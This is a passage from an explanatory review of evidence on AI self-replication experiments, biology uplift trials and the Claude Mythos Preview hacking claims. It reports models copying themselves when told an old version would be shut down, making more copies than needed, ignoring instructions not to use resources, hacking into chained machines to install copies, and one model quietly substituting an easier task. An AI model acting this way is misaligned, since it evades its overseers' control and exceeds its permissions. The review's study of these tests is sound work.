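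Part of the trouble was that there was no single red line. A consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others ruled out AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Fudan systems arguably crossed that line because they needed no help, although the researchers had told them to make the copies. One of OpenAI's criteria for its highest risk level was that a model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". The Fudan test did not require the systems to make money or operate outside a test environment.

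Nine successes out of ten could therefore meet one definition of self-replication and fall far short of another, much as Oort's missing mass depended on which stars counted as visible. Pan and colleagues mention a more demanding version, in which the AI must first earn money and buy or rent hardware. They leave it to future work, but their title doesn't reflect that limit.

### The team's defence

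Three months later, the team answered the main objection in a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 32 models ten trials each. The definition of self-replication now required the copy to run on a device the system "has access to". In practice, this was a second virtual computer on the same physical server, and the instructions included the login details.

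According to the abstract, 11 of the 32 models succeeded at least once, though the number is nine in other passages. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three of ten trials.

Pan and colleagues argue that obtaining computers and copying oneself are separate abilities. People may give an AI agent access to other devices for convenience, or the agent may come across login details while doing something else. This is a good reason to measure copying separately, but copying is still only part of the danger. The paper also blurs this distinction by labelling the login step "resource acquisition", although the researchers had supplied the computer and the login details.

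OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on related tasks and reported minimal risk. In the second part of their defence, Pan and colleagues attribute those results to weak elicitation. Their own set-up made the model plan three steps ahead and list the information it still lacked.

They may be right, but the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's tasks was to set up a different model as a working service, and OpenAI did not count runs in which its model quietly substituted an easier one. Because the Fudan team used other models and other tasks, its results cannot show how much of the disagreement came from elicitation.

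The follow-up also reports that a system copied itself "without explicit instructions". In that test, the researchers asked a Qwen model to keep the system running through an upgrade. The model read in a file that the old version would be shut down permanently, and then copied itself to another device. Nobody had told it to replicate, but the researchers had given it a goal that copying would serve, so this is weak evidence that a model would copy itself spontaneously.

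### RepliBench and the component skills

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that splits self-replication into separate skills. To copy itself, a model has to obtain its weights and computing power, install the copy and keep it running. Some tasks cover what the critics found missing from the Fudan test, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

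AISI has tracked progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in sequence without being detected. If a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts.

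The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This is surprising if copying is the trivial part, as the Fudan team's critics thought. Copying was probably easier for the Fudan systems because they had a suitable machine and ready-made scripts.

AISI's report defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", and AISI found no evidence of models trying to do this. The 60% figure therefore measures only skills that self-replication would require.

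### Why a rerun would not have settled the dispute

A rerun of the first Fudan test would probably have produced similar success rates, but that would not have answered the critics. They were disputing what the rates meant, and more trials would not have made the loose definition of success any more precise.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a new test by different people that included both of the original models. This was better than a rerun, but it did not settle the matter either. The lab put each model in charge of an online service on a cluster of computers, overloaded the service and told the model to restore it. The instructions did not mention copying, but starting more copies of a service is a common remedy for overload, and the lab supplied an operating manual.

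In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Qwen2.5 72B copied itself in all ten trials and Llama 3.1 70B in seven, compared with nine and five at Fudan. Those results agree well for so few trials. But the Fudan team had concluded that both models had crossed the red line, while Shanghai AI Lab concluded that none of the models it tested had crossed any red line.

The lab also looked at restraint, which a success rate for copying does not measure. Qwen2.5 made 66 copies in all, and in every trial it made more than the job needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, made 20 and never made more than it needed. When the lab told the models not to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, but a newer Qwen model still copied itself in nine trials out of ten.

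The same laboratory reported a harder test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An automatic process kept shutting down the model's copies, so the model could succeed only by setting up a separate service that the process couldn't reach. Qwen2.5 72B launched new copies in eight of ten trials but never completed the full task. Its success rate was therefore either 80% or zero, depending on which outcome counts as self-replication.

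### Copying onto machines the model had to break into

In the Fudan tests, the systems already had access to the target machine, and RepliBench scores each skill separately. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, combined two of the steps. Each model had to break into another computer and then install a working AI system there.

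| Model | What it had to copy | Successes | Rate, refusals excluded | Rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Qwen model | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | A Qwen model | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 19% | 7% |
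| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. Each made 36 attempts, so random error cannot plausibly explain the rise from 2 successes to 29 (81%). But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could break in and install an AI system, not how often it could copy itself.

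Three of the four Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a computer in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a computer in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth computer, in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

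This largely answers the objection that a model could copy itself only where it already had access. It also suggests a model might not need to earn money if it can take over computers instead. But the researchers had prepared the targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and had enough computing power to run the copy. The instructions also named the computer to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside experiments is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable hardware, and they did not test whether models could find them.

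Companies have since changed their red lines. Air and colleagues report that autonomous replication no longer triggers Anthropic's stronger "ASL-3" safeguards under its 2026 safety policy. OpenAI has moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not hold up releases.

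## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, 2023 to 2026

The main fear about AI and biology is that a chatbot might guide someone without training through work that used to need a specialist. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who use AI with people who don't. The group without AI normally has internet access, because anyone can search the web.

### Demonstrations without a comparison group

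The first demonstrations, in 2023, had no comparison group. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, reported a classroom exercise at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training split into three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking chatbots to help plan a deliberate pandemic. The only data were the groups' own reports of what they had found and how hard it had been to get answers.

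Soice and colleagues described the work as a qualitative exercise without detailed records and published it because they found the results concerning. All three groups of students used chatbots, had heard experts discuss the risks beforehand, and could use search engines on their own devices. The exercise therefore could not separate what the chatbots contributed from what the students already knew or could have looked up.

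*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an analysis from the same month, called it "an open question" whether chatbots taught such subjects any better than search engines. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) later made a similar point about a group of demonstrations, including the MIT exercise and one of OpenAI's own. Models would share hazardous information, but nobody had shown that they made it easier to get than the internet did. The engineer in the reservoir example would be in the same position after reading the reservoir meter but not the customers' meters.

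### Two controlled studies from January 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 added the missing group. Both are now history, since they tested models from 2023.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran an exercise for RAND, a US research institute, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, and eight experts rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

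Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have been nearly a quarter of the internet-only score.

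Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third team was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and came first, apparently because its members read the scientific literature carefully. The judges scored its plan, though, without the round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With only 12 main teams, differences like these could easily hide a modest effect of AI. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured that chatbot's safeguards.

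RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group (quoted in Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Walsh thought this might overstate the results because the study tested only planning. The study also cannot show that there was no improvement, because its confidence interval does not exclude one of 0.8 points.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

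Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The experts may have gained more because they had a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

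### What a 100-person trial can miss

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely (usually defined as less than 5% of the time) produce a difference at least that large. The power of a trial is its probability of getting a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Both depend on random error, which is smaller when the groups are larger.

OpenAI analysed experts and students separately, so each comparison was between 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without. Suppose that scores within each group scatter by 1.5 points, which is an invented but plausible figure. The random error of the difference between the two averages is then:

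1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.42 points

In a test that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did, the group with AI must lead by about 0.7 points for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance can make the measured lead smaller than the true improvement, so the true improvement has to be about 1.1 points for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

OpenAI's actual test was stricter because it involved 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two cohorts). At the 5% level, two or three of these would look significant by chance. The standard correction lowers the level for each comparison to 0.1%. To reach that level, the group with AI must lead by about 1.4 points, and the true improvement must be about 1.8 points for an 80% chance of detection. A true improvement of one point, more than OpenAI observed, would go undetected in about four out of five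 trials.

A trial of this size could therefore miss an effect that most readers would call large, and OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. In a footnote, it added that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else. Correcting for multiple tests was reasonable, because choosing the one favourable test afterwards is a common way to produce false findings. But OpenAI also noted that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, and in a test for danger a missed effect may do far more harm than a false alarm.

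"No significant difference" can therefore mean either that there is no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. The way to tell is to check the largest effect consistent with the data. RAND and OpenAI could rule out only a dramatic improvement. Hubble could rule out van Maanen's rotations when he failed to find them, because the shifts he was looking for were nearly eight times his uncertainty.

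### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reported a stronger effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

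According to Anthropic's summary, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, "received much higher scores" than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

This differs sharply from RAND's result, but the trials differed in more than the model. RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, while Anthropic's participants did not, and the tasks and grading were different. Anthropic's groups were also very small, with nine people in each. If scores varied as much as in the example above, the true difference would have to be about 1.8 points out of 10 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Small trials reach significance only when the observed difference is large, so their significant results tend to exaggerate the real effect. The trial is reasonable evidence that Claude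 Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. By early 2025 AI systems were outscoring biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But few researchers had tested whether AI helped beginners do laboratory work, and their studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

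Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks, working alone and without instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

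The preregistered main measure was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so people with AI might have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

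Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, in which case about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, roughly one time in four.

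The other measures mostly favoured AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. On one of those four, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The team also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with AI reached 21 of them more often than people without it. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The results suggest a modest benefit, but there may be none.

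The trial's results are hard to reconcile with AI raising the share of people who finished by more than about 7 percentage points. In a survey before the results, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, a gain of 15 points. The ratio they forecast, a little over two to one, is still within the confidence interval. Their clearest mistake was to expect too many people to succeed in both groups.

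*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published that same month, found a large effect on a different kind of task. It tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores for experts using the internet on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

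| Published | Study | What people did | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mouton and colleagues | Wrote attack plans in teams | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| January 2024 | OpenAI, experts | Answered written tasks | 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| January 2024 | OpenAI, students | Answered written tasks | 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
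| May 2025 | Anthropic | Wrote acquisition plans | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24 to 2.62) |

The more recent studies found large gains on written and computer-based tasks, but not in laboratory work. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing or watching. Active Site's participants gave some support to this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while the people without it came to think it would have helped them more than they had first thought.

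### A reanalysis of the laboratory trial

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio challenged that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on one task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer.

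In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right materials but chose the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% calculated from the original 56.

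The reanalysis does not change the trial's main result, but it shows that bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures that readers had blamed on clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. They concede that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Measuring how many more people would succeed with good advice would require a new trial, since the old transcripts can only show where the advice was wrong.

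### Why these trials are hard to repeat

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. Four people worked on it full time for more than a year, which included design, pilot tests, ethics approval and recruitment. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise such a study, since a good set of written biology questions can cost as much to build. But a company can reuse the questions on each new model, whereas each trial needs new participants because the previous ones have gained eight weeks of laboratory experience.

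Secrecy and safety add to the difficulty. OpenAI kept its tasks and marking scheme private to avoid spreading dangerous information, so outsiders can't repeat its study exactly. It also limited the number of participants, because everyone who takes part learns something about a dangerous subject. Even a summary of the method that is safe to publish may be incomplete, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the STREAM reporting standard doesn't cover human uplift studies.

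Laboratory trials also take far longer than the days or few weeks that AI companies typically have between finishing a model and releasing it. By METR's count, four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 only in August, after more than half of their sessions. The results appeared six months after the last session and the reanalysis almost nine months after that. RAND and OpenAI had also published about half a year after the date of the models they tested.

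METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The proposal only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release when a trial turns out badly. Companies can't do this for models whose weights anyone can download. In any case, METR thinks companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.

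### Did the alarm come too early, or the trials too late?

On one reading of this record, the early alarms went beyond the evidence. The 2023 demonstrations could not show uplift because they had no comparison group. The first controlled studies found little or none, and two years later much better models still did not significantly help beginners finish the work in a laboratory. If the models of mid-2025 gave only modest help there, those of 2023 very probably gave less. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks are rare, which suggests that something other than a lack of information holds most attackers back.

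On the other reading, the trials lag behind the models. The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts were made by models that have since been replaced. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many written biology tests are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which are thought to matter most for real risks. The trials may also have understated what the models of the time could do. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture of their work, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues the models working alone often beat the novices using them. These are further examples of weak elicitation, in this case by the participants. But people who want to cause harm may be no better at using a chatbot, so a trial with better-trained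 participants would not necessarily be more realistic.

Both readings can be right because they concern different models. The laboratory trial is good evidence against the claim that chatbots in 2023 could make an untrained person competent, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Rubin and Ford, by contrast, could correct Babcock's curve for Andromeda three decades later because they were measuring the same galaxy. A laboratory trial with new models would measure something new, so even a large effect would not prove that Soice and colleagues had been right in 2023.

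The Active Site result still gives later trials a baseline, because it established how often beginners succeed without AI. METR reports that the result also led several experts to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the result and each other's estimates. The same forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed, they would associate that with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

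## Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking claims of April 2026

Outsiders took months to check the laboratory trial of AI and biology, but began checking a major claim about hacking within two days. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. By 9 April the security start-up AISLE had published a counter-study and added an important qualification to it. AISI published its own tests within about a week of the announcement.

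### Anthropic's claims and evidence

The announcement covered finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means making a program go wrong in a way that benefits an attacker, for instance by giving them control of the computer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. They said they had identified thousands of serious flaws, and that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a working exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

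Anthropic withheld most of the evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues described a few repaired flaws in full, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For some of the others, they published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

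The estimate of thousands of serious flaws rested partly on a sample. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its human reviewers the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify.

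Anthropic's evidence on exploiting flaws was stronger because it gave older models the same tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. In another test, which used about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 and took full control of ten programs, compared with none for Opus 4.6. By these figures, the model had improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to random error, but Anthropic ran and scored the tests itself.

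Few outsiders could replicate the hacking claims, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations and had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use to repair their software before other developers released similar models. Some critics dismissed the restrictions as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a wider programme, with three levels of access, that security professionals can apply to.

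### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview on its own tasks and independently replicated the general claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. It did not check the claim about thousands of unknown flaws in real software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks, which require a model to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

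Each of those tasks tests a single skill. To see whether the model could combine skills, AISI used the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it had used to measure the effect of larger token budgets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

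The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported instead that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on one.

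In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table includes a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed the 32-step attack | Completed the industrial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | never |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
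| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts per model, chance could have made the rise from three to six larger or smaller than the real improvement. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities in the month since its launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a different account in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reports that Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, and that some of the first outside tests had used an earlier internal version. If so, AISI's April result understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic had announced.

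The May results also weakened any claim that no other model could match Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though the stronger version was still ahead. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

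By then AISI's single-skill tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though AISI estimated that each required at least eight hours of expert work. AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit it keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. The tasks were too short to show where Mythos Preview would start to fail, a different problem from 2024, when a restrictive set-up had hidden part of what GPT-4 Turbo could do.

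### AISLE's counter-study

Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, which can use models from several developers, and the company would lose business if customers decided that only Anthropic's restricted model could do the work. But Fort published the full transcripts of his tests, so readers do not have to rely on his summary.

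Fort started with a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. He cut out the function that contained it, explained where the function's input came from, and asked eight models to assess the code. All eight found the flaw. Most were small and cheap, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, but DeepSeek R1 had 671 billion in total. The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another labeled the code secure.

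A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort responded by giving six models both versions, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time. A model that flags both versions has not shown that it can tell flawed code from safe code. Fort added these results to his article on 9 April and noted that his prompt had probably encouraged the models to look for flaws.

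### Why a marked passage is easier

Fort had already done much of the search by isolating the function that contained the flaw. A model that makes few enough errors to be useful on one function can still raise too many false alarms to be useful on a whole operating system. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has roughly 35,000 files. If a model recognised every real flaw but wrongly flagged 1% of files, someone looking for a single flaw in the kernel would have to pick it out from about 350 false alarms.

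An attacker then has to exploit the flaw. Fort also asked the models how to do this, after telling them which of the system's protections would not get in the way. Most gave sensible answers, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get past one obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody tested them. Fort said his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

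His first study is therefore good evidence that some of the showcased flaws could be recognised without a restricted model. It has little bearing on exploitation, which was Anthropic's greater worry. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most.

### Searching whole codebases

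In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer the objection that he had told the models where to look. He built a simple program that sends each file to a cheap model and then has a model review every reported flaw several times before accepting it. He first tested the program on the known FreeBSD flaw, this time using the whole 1,653-line file.

Fort included three models in both comparisons of flawed and repaired code. The table shows how often each reported the flaw.

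| Model | Flawed function | Repaired function | Flawed file | Repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All three | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

With more code to read and a review stage, the models missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms. The numbers are small, but they fit Fort's argument that a good system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

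Fort then ran the program on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of reported flaws passed the program's own review. With help from AI coding assistants, his team examined the 30 or 40 highest-ranked flaws and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them and began committing a fix. Using the models for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

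The scan supports a stronger claim than the first study did. Cheap models can point to real, unreported bugs in a large operating system without anyone first picking out the relevant code, if people and other AI tools sort the results. The scan does not show that the models would have led anyone to the showcased flaw, because Fort reports testing them for that flaw only on the file that contains it. Fort argues that this makes no difference, since the program reads each file separately. That is reasonable for spotting the flaw, but in a full scan a reviewer would also have to notice it among hundreds of other reports.

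In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside security blogger, clearbluejar, soon looked into this problem by running Fort's program with two open models on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw. Both models seemed to miss it. One of them, Google's Gemma, had described a safety check that was not in the code. The blogger first thought the models weren't good enough, but Gemma then found the flaw in all 17 further runs on the same file. The other model had found the flaw but discarded it on review. When the blogger repeated the review, the flaw survived 11 times out of 14.

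The false alarms continued. Gemma's first run had reported 30 flaws, but when the blogger compared them all with the code, only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw in question. Adding a stage that tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 to 5. When the blogger gave this stage the known flaw five times, it kept the flaw every time. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, so this check also came from someone with a stake in the argument that the system matters more than the model. The code and the records of the runs are public.

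### How much better was Mythos Preview at finding flaws?

The companies that used Mythos Preview did report far more flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also brought a lot of money and attention. As in the 2023 exercise at MIT, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many flaws the same effort would have found with older models.

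The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already used several other AI tools to look for flaws in its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, did compare it with other models. According to The Decoder, XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW called the model a major advance, but also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

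These results are fairly consistent. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws, but a buyer could get much of the same benefit by spending more on an older or cheaper model. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The evidence for a sudden jump is much stronger for exploiting flaws, where Anthropic's comparisons and the outside benchmarks agree.

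### The attack on HAWK

Outsiders needed access to Mythos Preview to check most of the April claims. In July, Anthropic published a result that anyone with a large enough computer could check without the model. The result concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme intended to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that the US standards institute was still considering in May, after 18 months of evaluation.

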